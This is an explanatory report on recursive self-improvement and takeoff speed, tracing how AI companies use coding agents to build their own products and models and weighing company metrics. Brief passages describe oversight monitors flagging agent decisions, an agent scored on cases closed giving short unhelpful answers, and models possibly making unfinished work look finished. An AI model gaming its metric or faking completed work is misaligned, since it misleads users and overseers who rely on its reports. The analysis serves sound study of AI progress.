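# AI agents that build AI products: recursive self-improvement in company practice and its implications for takeoff speed

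## What recursive self-improvement and takeoff speed mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which are then better at developing the next ones. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. People usually discuss the two together because the most common reason for expecting a fast takeoff is that AI will speed up its own development.

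Recursive self-improvement and takeoff speed were matters of speculation for decades, but what companies do is now relevant to both. AI companies build their products and models with the help of AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, such as running code and reading the results. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 says that these agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects they propose and test ideas of their own. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Handing such work over to AI systems, in part or in full, is called AI research automation.

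People disagree about where using AI to build AI will lead. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held for people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants knew that companies already used their best models to build better ones. Those with strong views on where this leads mostly fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced capabilities and the other expecting slower progress that levels off early. Some observers consider the practice about as dramatic as the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

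### Good's argument

The idea of an explosion comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had served on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can put it to work designing an even better one, and that at this point an "explosion" will clearly occur. The version that everyone quotes is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). By Good's own note on the text, it grew out of talks in October 1962 and January 1963. The argument has four steps:

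1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

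Steps 1 to 3 are close to true by definition. The argument depends mainly on step 4, which needs assumptions that Good's passage leaves out. Each machine has to improve on its predecessor by enough to keep the process going, even as the easy improvements run out. Progress also has to be limited by design skill rather than by chips, electricity or the time experiments take to run. The passage gives no timescale, so an explosion over fifty years would fit it as well as one over a weekend.

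The 1959 version is in one respect closer to the present case, because it requires only a machine that is good at designing machines. An AI system that excelled at AI research and was mediocre at everything else would qualify. Good (1962) also allowed for a machine that improves itself, for example by becoming larger, instead of designing its replacement. Most current discussion is about successors, but agents that rewrite the software around them are a modern counterpart to self-modification.

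### How companies make a model and a coding product

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Its training starts with pretraining, in which a program goes through a vast amount of text and adjusts the model's weights a little at each step. The weights are numbers, which *Understanding AI*, a primer for newcomers, likens to knobs. Further training follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in simulated environments and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. After that the weights stay fixed, and the company runs the model for its users. All of this takes compute, the computing power that companies use to train models, run them and carry out experiments.

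A coding product such as Anthropic's Claude Code consists of a finished model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Engineers can improve the product a good deal by changing the harness, without retraining the model.

The research behind a new model is harder to itemise. O\*NET, the US database that economists use to track automation, describes about 1,000 jobs, but its tasks for computer scientists are as broad as "analyze problems to develop solutions". The research institute Epoch AI drew up something finer in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a list of more than sixty tasks in six phases:

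- Decide: choose which questions and ideas to pursue.
- Design: turn an idea into an experiment that could test it.
- Build: write the code and prepare the data and environments.
- Run: carry out training runs, keep the computing clusters healthy and serve models to users.
- Analyse: work out what the results mean.
- Communicate: pass the findings on to those who act on them.

Epoch AI decided against sorting the tasks by stage of training, partly because some tasks, such as writing experiment code, occur in every stage. It acknowledges that the list is limited because it describes how humans do the work. AI systems might not need to write each other memos, and they might make progress in ways that are nothing like today's research.

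Agents have advanced unevenly across these phases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay that includes internal company data, reports that its Claude models match or exceed skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. The missing skill is usually called research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. In Epoch AI's terms, agents are strongest at building and running, and weaker at deciding and at the harder parts of analysis.

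### Four things that go by the name of self-improvement

The phrase "AI that improves itself" now refers to at least four activities, only some of which make the model more capable.

In the most common case, a fixed model writes the code of the product it runs in. If Claude writes a new feature for Claude Code, customers get a better product, but the model's weights don't change, so the feature doesn't directly make the model more capable. There can be an indirect effect on model capability, because Anthropic's researchers use Claude Code for their own investigations, and a better tool for customers may also be a better tool for building the next model. The size of this effect has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the amount of code written.

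An agent can also rewrite its own harness to give itself better tools, notes or ways of checking its work. This makes the system as a whole more capable and may help the agent with the next rewrite, so a small loop exists, but the model's weights stay fixed. Toner and colleagues count the creation of new tools for models as AI research and development, which seems right. CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation* adds a slower route, in which what companies learn from building systems around models contributes to later advances in the models themselves.

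Feedback into the weights begins when AI does part of the work of training its successor. An employee of a frontier company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone. Companies also use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions. This work affects what the next model can do, but people still do some of the steps, and the slowest of those steps limits how quickly each model can help improve the next.

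In the last case, AI does all of the work. AISI use "recursive self-improvement" in this strict sense, to mean full automation of the process with no need for human intervention, and Anthropic use it for a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor. Other writers use the term more loosely, so "full" RSI is a clearer name for development that needs no human work. Full RSI has not happened. Anthropic wrote in the essay that "we are not there yet", and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in September 2026 that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quoted with approval.

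### Automation levels

Epoch AI's list includes a scale that grades each task from 0 to 5 by how much of the work AI does. Anthropic adopted the scale in September 2026 for an index of how much of the company's own development work Claude performs, which it introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the index's levels as AL0 to AL5.

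| Level | Epoch AI's name | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| AL1 | Marginal | AI is handy now and then for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text; the work itself does not change |
| AL2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| AL3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
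| AL4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| AL5 | Autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". The scale is also limited because it applies to tasks. Narayanan expects AI to take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, while humans keep the essential but hard-to-formalise work between tasks. If so, a company could reach AL5 on every listed task and still be some way from full RSI.

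Ajeya Cotra of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, avoids that problem by grading AI research as a whole. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) asks what would happen if all the humans stopped work. At "adequacy", AI research would continue without them, however slowly. At "parity", removing the AI systems would hurt progress more than removing the humans. At "supremacy", removing the humans would make research go faster, much as a human partner now hinders a chess program. In April 2026 Cotra thought that agents had probably not reached adequacy, and that it would be hard to notice when they did, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it.

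### Takeoff speed

The oldest standard definition classifies takeoffs by how much calendar time they take. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that writers who use such terms are generally vague about what would count as a takeoff.

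In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest world growth anyone has lived through. Christiano thinks the disagreement over takeoff speed is mostly about whether weaker systems will already have transformed the world before powerful AI arrives. There is some historical support for expecting a slower doubling first. AI Impacts found only two periods, both before 3000 BC, in which world output seems to have doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a span four times as long.

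World output can also be a misleading measure of takeoff speed. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, argues that AI could advance gradually while remaining a small part of the economy until just before it becomes transformative. Output would then barely move for years and suddenly jump, so Christiano's test would register a fast takeoff even though technical progress was slow. The researcher Tom Davidson uses a measure closer to the technology, the time from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the resulting takeoff, which is gradual but still fast, to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down.

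None of these definitions refers to what AI companies can measure about themselves, such as code, experiments and the time between models. Development could speed up a great deal inside a laboratory before the effects appeared in output or employment. Toner and colleagues considered a scenario in which development accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the laboratory.

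### From more code to an accelerating loop

The argument from company practice to takeoff therefore has several steps: agents produce more code, more code leads to more research, more research leads to faster AI progress, and faster progress yields better agents, which accelerates the loop. Any of these steps can fail even if the others hold. Narayanan wrote out a similar chain with "not equal" signs between the terms: task delegation, task automation, process automation, faster progress, RSI and an intelligence explosion.

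More code does not necessarily mean more research. Anthropic concedes that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. People also have to deal with the agents' output. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and employees had begun building tools just to keep track of the agents.

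More research does not necessarily mean proportionally faster progress. Researcher uplift is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. Research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress as a whole goes with AI's help, and it is usually smaller because experiments also need compute. How much uplift a given speed-up requires is disputed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes an Anthropic estimate to imply that doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to work about forty times as fast, and argues for a figure nearer five. Narayanan worries that researchers who all rely on similar models will converge on similar ideas, so that each gets more done but the field as a whole gains less.

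If AI help doubles the pace of development and the factor stays at two, progress is twice as fast but does not keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation of AI must help more than the last, by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next improvement. A software intelligence explosion is the case in which better algorithms alone sustain this acceleration, with the amount of computing hardware held fixed.

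Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the step before that one. The threshold is met when overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. The second condition matters because a company can also speed up by buying more compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interpreted METR's November investigation of Anthropic as showing that the company had already crossed this threshold. Cotra also concluded that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year, but this holds only if the acceleration compounds.

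## Case reports: how AI companies use agents to build their own products

The first step in that argument, agents producing working code, is the easiest to document because engineers at AI companies have described in some detail how they built particular products. Such cases can prove that something is possible, but they are much weaker evidence of what is typical, since companies publicise their successes. They also rarely show how long the work would have taken without AI, because nobody repeats the job without it. Almost every time saving below is an estimate by someone who did the work or by their employer.

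### Claude Code

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and wanted to learn the company's API. In a spring 2026 interview with Platformer, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he recalled that the first version of Claude Code took a couple of days to build. It ran in the terminal, so he didn't have to build an interface. One of its first uses was to report what music he was listening to. Within a few weeks, much of the company was using it every day.

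Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Soon afterwards, Cherny and his colleague Cat Wu discussed it in *Claude Code*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, where Wu named the three members of the original team. Cherny guessed that Claude had written 80 to 90% of the code, and Wu added that people reviewed a lot of it. Cherny still did some jobs by hand, such as intricate changes to how the program organises its data, because explaining them to Claude took longer than doing them.

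People stopped writing the remaining share of the code by hand that autumn. In December Cherny wrote, in a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that he had merged 259 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) in thirty days and that Claude Code had written every line. The changes added about 40,000 lines and removed about 38,000, a net gain of about 2,000. A month later Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before. In the spring interview he said Claude Code had been writing all of its own code for over six months. The three statements are consistent and suggest that this began around November 2025, but they all come from Cherny.

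Cherny says coding is "solved" for the kind he does, on fairly new and simple codebases, but models still make mistakes in the huge, complicated ones some of Anthropic's customers have. People who quote him often leave out this caveat. He also told Platformer that typing code used to fill perhaps half of his day. Eliminating that half and changing nothing else could at most double what he gets done. Any larger gain has to come from agents helping with debugging, planning and the rest of the job.

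Human review has been shrinking too, Wu and her colleague Thariq Shihipar told Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. By July 2026 designated "code owners" still read every change to the core of the product, but Claude alone reviewed many changes to its outer layers. Over more than six months, the team went from human review of everything to dropping it for particular files once the automated reviewer seemed to catch every problem in them. When a bug causes an incident, the team adds the responsible change to the tests for the reviewer. There is good reason to keep the code owners, since Anthropic estimates that automated review would have caught only roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai site. Catching that third would still have helped, because its engineers had missed all of them.

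Wu also told Willison that an internal version of Claude Tag, an agent that works inside the company's chat channels and can respond to bug reports unprompted, lands 65% of the product team's pull requests. The team still uses Claude Code for its most complex tasks, so the 65% probably includes a lot of small fixes. Wu said that getting from an idea to a built product used to take six to twelve months and now takes perhaps a week. The older process included months of customer interviews, negotiation between departments and specification writing, so part of the saving comes from skipping those steps.

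In 2025, Wu described Claude Code as the team's one way to make Anthropic's researchers more productive. Cherny says the company wanted a coding product partly because it would help build better coding models. Neither quantified the effect.

### Cowork

Cowork, which Anthropic launched in January 2026, is a version of Claude Code for people who don't program. Cherny told Fortune (2026) that his team built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Cowork was built in under two weeks using Claude Code* reports that Claude Code wrote "pretty much" all of the code.

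Felix Rieseberg, who works on Cowork, confirmed the ten days in Latent Space's *Why Anthropic Thinks AI Should Have Its Own Computer*, but pointed out that Anthropic had already been making similar prototypes for about a year and a half, and the team picked the right pieces out of them. The team also didn't have to rebuild Claude Code, which Cowork runs inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that limits the damage an agent can do). Ten days is therefore how long it took to assemble a product from existing parts, and a poor guide to how quickly agents could build one from scratch.

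Rieseberg also described a more general change in how the team makes decisions. It now has agents build all the candidate designs, tries them on a small group and keeps the best, whereas it might once have debated two designs. Testing can thus replace some of the judgement that people used to exercise before anything was built. This works well for features that testers can compare quickly, but it would work less well in model research, where trying a candidate may require an expensive training run.

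### A million lines in eleven days

Claude Code runs on Bun, a program that executes JavaScript code. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives an unusually full account of how he, as Bun's creator, used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had plagued Bun. The job took 11 days in May 2026 and about $165,000 of model use at public prices. At the peak about 64 copies of Claude were working at once, and much of the work used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. It went roughly as follows:

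1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of memory had to last.
2. He tried the procedure on three files.
3. He started it on all 1,448. About two minutes in, agents began interfering with one another's work through version-control commands, so he had Claude change the instructions to forbid these.
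4. One agent wrote each piece of code. At least two others, which saw the changes but none of the writer's reasoning, looked for ways in which it was wrong.
5. Further groups of agents fixed the compiler errors and then the failing tests, until the whole test suite passed on all six platforms. Sumner checked that the tests were really running, and merged the result.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the agents and read their output. When something went wrong, he changed the procedure that produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand. In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz traced 88 of the more than 6,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to Sumner's own computer.

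Conditions for the rewrite were close to ideal, because the old program served as an exact specification and Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks that worked regardless of the programming language. Most new products have neither. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed, but it also fixed 128 bugs in the old version.

The 11 days also cover only the work up to the merge. Claude Code's users received the new version on 17 June, 45 days after the work began, and Willison (2026) inspected his own installation and confirmed that it was there. Startup became 10% faster on Linux and otherwise, in Sumner's words, "barely anyone noticed". The change was meant to go unnoticed, but this means that users got almost the same product as before from a million new lines of code.

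Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year to do the rewrite by hand. But he says the team would never have attempted that and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time, so the estimate should not be counted as three engineer-years of labour saved.

### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lopopolo's team at OpenAI spent five months building an internal product without typing any of the code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and the team's internal tools. Lopopolo's slogan for the arrangement was "Humans steer. Agents execute." The product had daily users inside the company and some testers outside it. According to a summary of Lopopolo's account, the team grew from three engineers to seven, made its first commit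 in late August 2025, produced over a million lines and averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day.

According to ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code*, the product Codex built was itself an agent, for analysing data, and the team also did without human code review. Codex wrote the project's tests and tools too, so some of its output became part of the environment it worked in.

Lopopolo estimates that the team needed about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. But engineers working by hand would probably have written a shorter program, since a million lines is nearly twice the length of Bun before its rewrite. A better comparison would be with the time they would have needed to build a product that did the same job, which nobody can observe.

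The ban on hand-written code was also deliberate, because the team wanted to find out what it would take to work that way. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, treats the ban as a way to force the team to build a good harness, and argues that a harness should direct human input to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it. Nicholson (2025), in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, describes a different stated standard elsewhere at OpenAI, where engineers use Codex for planning, debugging and documentation while people remain "fully accountable for every line that ships". The lack of review therefore looks specific to this experiment.

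### Repairs to the machinery of research

Besides building products, companies use agents to fix the systems that train and serve their models, where a delay can directly hold up research. Anthropic describes two examples.

In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, because fixing other people's bugs is slow and requires keeping a lot of unfamiliar code in mind. According to Anthropic, the work would not have been done otherwise. The gain, as with Bun, is therefore a more reliable system, and the four-year estimate reflects how unattractive the job was.

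The other example is more likely to show a real time saving, because somebody would have had to do the work. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days, which makes Claude 8 to 12 times as fast, assuming eight-hour days. Anthropic picked this incident to illustrate a class of open-ended tasks in which Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, so a typical attempt would look less impressive.

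OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides indirect evidence from researchers' requests for help. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. The report says that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding sessions entirely so that it could work on other improvements. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. The obvious explanation is that researchers now ask an agent first, though better infrastructure or more experienced staff could have contributed. A decline in requests is in one respect more convincing than an estimate of time saved, because it is based on what researchers did and doesn't require anyone to imagine working without AI.

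Agents can also help researchers examine their hunches sooner. OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) profiles Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher at the company who comes up with hypotheses about training data himself and has Codex turn them into interactive charts.

### Practice at other companies

The practice extends well beyond these two companies, but the other accounts are less detailed. Fortune reports that Microsoft's major engineering teams have widely adopted Claude Code, although Microsoft sells a rival coding tool. Engineers at Ramp, a financial software company, describe using agents to write and review code, monitor the running product and find the causes of incidents in *Office Hours with Boris Cherny*, an Anthropic customer showcase.

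Zhao Zhimin's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese survey of self-improving AI, gives two more examples. At the video company Kuaishou, agents in a system called AgentX propose changes, write the code and take part in online tests that compare the new version with the old. Google has said that long-running loops of agents helped refine its next model. The Google case is more relevant to takeoff because the agents worked on a model, but the survey gives no figures for how much they did. Zhao objects that such cases leave open the crucial question of whether the improved system is any better at making the next improvement.

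Companies that rent another company's models can improve only the system around those models. Salesforce's *Toward Self-Improving Agents* describes a procedure for this. A company defines what counts as better, and an automated process then looks for failures in the agent's real conversations, proposes changes to its prompts, tools or sequence of steps, tries them in simulation and keeps those that help. Salesforce is testing such loops internally and with selected customers, but the paper's main example comes from DoorDash, the delivery company. DoorDash used AI to check the labels on its food data and fed the results back into the system. It claims that this made development ten times as fast.

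These loops are only as good as their measure of success. Salesforce gives the example of an agent scored on cases closed when the company cares about cases resolved. The agent may learn to give short, unhelpful answers, which raise its score but make the service worse.

Salesforce argues that the improvements accumulate, so the loop gains value while the rented model loses it. This is partly a sales pitch, and Anthropic's experience with Claude Code is evidence against some of it. Shihipar told Willison that the team had cut Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions in its harness, by 80% for the newest models because the old examples and prohibitions were holding them back. So careful work on a harness can become worthless when the next model arrives. Tests probably stay useful longer, since Wu's team uses its collection to check each new model before switching to it.

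### Who decides what

In almost all of these cases, a person chose the goal and agents did most of the work of reaching it. Cherny described a similar division of labor in February 2026 when he explained why Anthropic was still hiring developers. He said that someone has to prompt the Claudes, talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next (quoted in Willison 2026).

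Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures this division of labour in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

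The typical session had about four rounds, and Claude took around ten actions per user instruction. That number fell to about eight when users kept control of execution and rose to about 16 when they left both planning and execution to Claude.

Users who understood their problem got more out of the agent. It took about 12 actions per instruction from users whom the model rated as experts at the task, compared with five for novices. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users with intermediate knowledge or better, after adjustment for the type and value of the task. Programming knowledge mattered less. In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven percentage points of that of software professionals.

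Most of the people behind the 70% and 20% figures were customers, so the split inside an AI company may be different. The method also gives every decision equal weight, so choosing to build Cowork would count the same as choosing the order of two small repairs. People who make few of the execution decisions may still need to stay involved. OpenAI found that over half of its researchers' successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. On the other hand, Anthropic's sample excludes sessions in which agents run without a person at the keyboard, where people presumably decide least.

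## Company records: code merged, agent hours and tasks completed

Unlike the case reports, company-wide logs don't rely on hand-picked cases. But companies still choose which measures to publish, and most of what they can count comes early in the chain from code to faster progress. OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and lists lines of code changed and experiments run as outputs. Researchers produce these in their daily work, but they are still inputs to making a better model.

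### Anthropic's merged code

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025. The figure counts the merged lines that the company's records can trace to Claude. It is probably too low, because the records miss some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes files generated by other programs rather than people. Anthropic's leaders had already given a public estimate of 90% or more, which also counts scripts and experimental code.

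By September the share was over 90%, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026), which took the number from Anthropic's October securities filing. The filing refers to "code contributions". If that term includes scripts and experiments, Anthropic's leaders were claiming the same share months earlier, and a change of definition accounts for some or all of the rise from 80%.

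The figures for output per engineer are harder to reconcile. Anthropic reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the filing, the multiple for the third quarter was over 45. Output per engineer had taken six quarters to grow eightfold, then apparently grew more than fivefold in one. Engineers may have begun running far more agents over the summer, or Anthropic may have changed what it counts. The earlier figure is for code "merged" and the later one for code "contributed", but this doesn't show whether the measure changed, because Anthropic used both words for the earlier data. Anthropic was also inconsistent about the baseline, since the same essay gives the eightfold increase once relative to 2024 and once relative to 2021–2025.

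Taken at face value, the figures leave an oddly large amount of code from sources other than Claude. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all typed by hand, eight times that is 800 lines, of which 160 came from other sources if Claude wrote 80%. Forty-five times is 4,500 lines, of which 450 came from other sources if Claude wrote 90%. Engineers who have largely stopped typing code are not typing more than four times as much as before. So either Claude's true share was far above 90% (about 98% would bring the remainder back to 100 lines), or most of the remainder consists of generated files and lines that the tracing missed.

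These records measure the volume of work, which has become easier to produce well beyond AI companies. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about a billion commits in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year, according to Anthropic. A large increase in one company's output is therefore weak evidence that the company has found a way to speed up research in particular.

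The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to productivity. If AI writes 90% of a company's code and people write as much as before, the company produces ten times as much code. But in October 2025 Redwood Research guessed that engineers at a company with that share of AI-written code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have no direct reason to pad their totals. Many of its employees also think that Claude's code, which they considered worse than human code in late 2025, is now about as good, although they don't all agree. But even well-written code may not be worth much. How much more research a company could do with eight times as much code depends on how far a shortage of code was holding research back.

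### Sessions that Claude judged successful

Anthropic's figure of 76% success on open-ended tasks comes closer to measuring useful work. A Claude model reads records of employees' Claude Code sessions and counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. The sessions fall into four groups: trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended. A task is open-ended if it has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Success in that group rose by 50 percentage points in the six months to May 2026, which implies a starting rate of about 26%.

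Some of the rise could reflect users' growing trust in Claude. Employees who trust it read its work less closely and correct it less often, so a session may show no sign of a mistake that a more suspicious user would have found. Anthropic also reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less and less, but growing trust could explain that too. And a judge that reads only the session can't account for a bug discovered three weeks later. The problem is worst for open-ended tasks, where even the engineer may not recognise a wrong answer.

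Claude may be too lenient when it judges Claude's work. Anthropic has published a check for this bias on a related measure, in which one Claude model judges whether another model or the human researcher proposed the better next step in a research session. In 127 cases where the human's choice had already been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it doesn't favour models indiscriminately. The check doesn't show that the judge is competent, because an impartial judge can still miss the errors that the agent missed.

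The increase from 26% to 76% is more believable than either figure. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount would inflate both figures, but most of the increase would remain. Scores could also have risen because newer models are better at making unfinished work look finished. That could explain some of the 50-point increase, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

### The automation index

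Anthropic's research automation index is an attempt to cover all of its model development, including work that never passes through Claude Code. IT之家 describes how the company built it, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds the weighting in the last step:

1. Anthropic took a sample of about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
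2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, in which broad kinds of work branch into narrower ones. Of these, 378 are at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how people at the company carry out each kind of task and how much of it AI does.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as grader, assigned an automation level from AL0 to AL5.
5. Anthropic weighted the tasks by human working time and calculated the share of work at each level.

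In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at least collaborative (AL3 or above), so close to two-thirds was exactly AL3. None was fully autonomous.

The increase from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect only a modest improvement in Claude. The 26% counts only work that reached AL4, so if a lot of work was just short of that level in February, much of it could have reached it at once. The task list also comes from July, so the February figure presumably required a person or model to reconstruct how people had been doing the same kinds of work months earlier.

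The sampling probably makes the index too high. Anthropic could sample only work that left a written record, and agents leave a record of everything they do. A researcher can drop a bad idea without leaving a record, even though that may be the most valuable decision of the week. Narayanan's concern about the work that falls between tasks is quite relevant here.

The 26% also doesn't translate directly into speed. If the work Claude leads took people no time and everything else took as long as before, people would need 74% of their former hours, and the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the AL3 work, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

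Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from the index to Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and to near full automation by the end of that year. The mid-2027 date is a reasonable reading of a steep curve. The later date requires work to reach AL5, but no measured work had reached that level by August, so the index contains no trend for that step.

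AL4 also assumes that a person is supervising, and Anthropic's monitoring data indicate how much there is to supervise. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that a real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week after the fact, and staff review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Engineers also watch their own agents, but at this volume automated systems have to do most of the checking.

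### Agent hours and spending at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how heavily its researchers use agents. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Its records cover most of their agent use, which it values at the prices outside customers pay for its models.

| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | 90th percentile, per day | Agent workdays |
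|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | not given | under 1 per human workday |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 | 3.1 per human workday |
| September | about $1,480 | about $11,200 | not given |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | 5.7 per researcher per day |

The August row comes from OpenAI's September report, and the March spending comes from the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October spending and the percentage increases over September. The September row is calculated from those increases.

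Median use grew about 170-fold between late March and October. OpenAI says that not all of the recent growth comes from researchers doing more. Switching to more expensive models also raises the total, and changes in the models' behavior or in the harness around them can too. A model that thinks for twice as long about the same question costs twice as much, whether or not the answer improves. The dollar figures are list prices, so they don't measure what OpenAI spent on computing.

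An agent workday is eight hours of an agent running, so one agent left on around the clock logs three per day. With its August figure, OpenAI claimed only that the agents ran for 3.1 times as many hours as people worked. Tunguz takes the figure as a claim that agents had made people three times as productive, and suggests that the gain may be just a machine working 24 hours while a human works eight. That is a fair warning against reading agent hours as a measure of productivity.

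Agent hours can rise without any more work getting done, for example if an agent keeps repeating the same steps. Many of the agents are subagents, which other agents start to split up a job. In October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of four or more simultaneous agents, but that count includes subagents, so a researcher who gave a single instruction could be in that group.

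A survey in the November report offers a rough way to convert agent hours into human hours. OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, alternatively, 30% of its compute. If output is proportional to headcount, a team that could lose 40% of its people and produce the same amount with agents must be about 1.67 times as productive per person. The agents then add two-thirds of a human workday per researcher. Spread over 5.7 agent workdays, that makes each agent workday worth a little under an hour of a person's time. The answers are hypothetical and the proportionality assumption is crude, but the estimate shows that an agent hour can be worth much less than a human hour.

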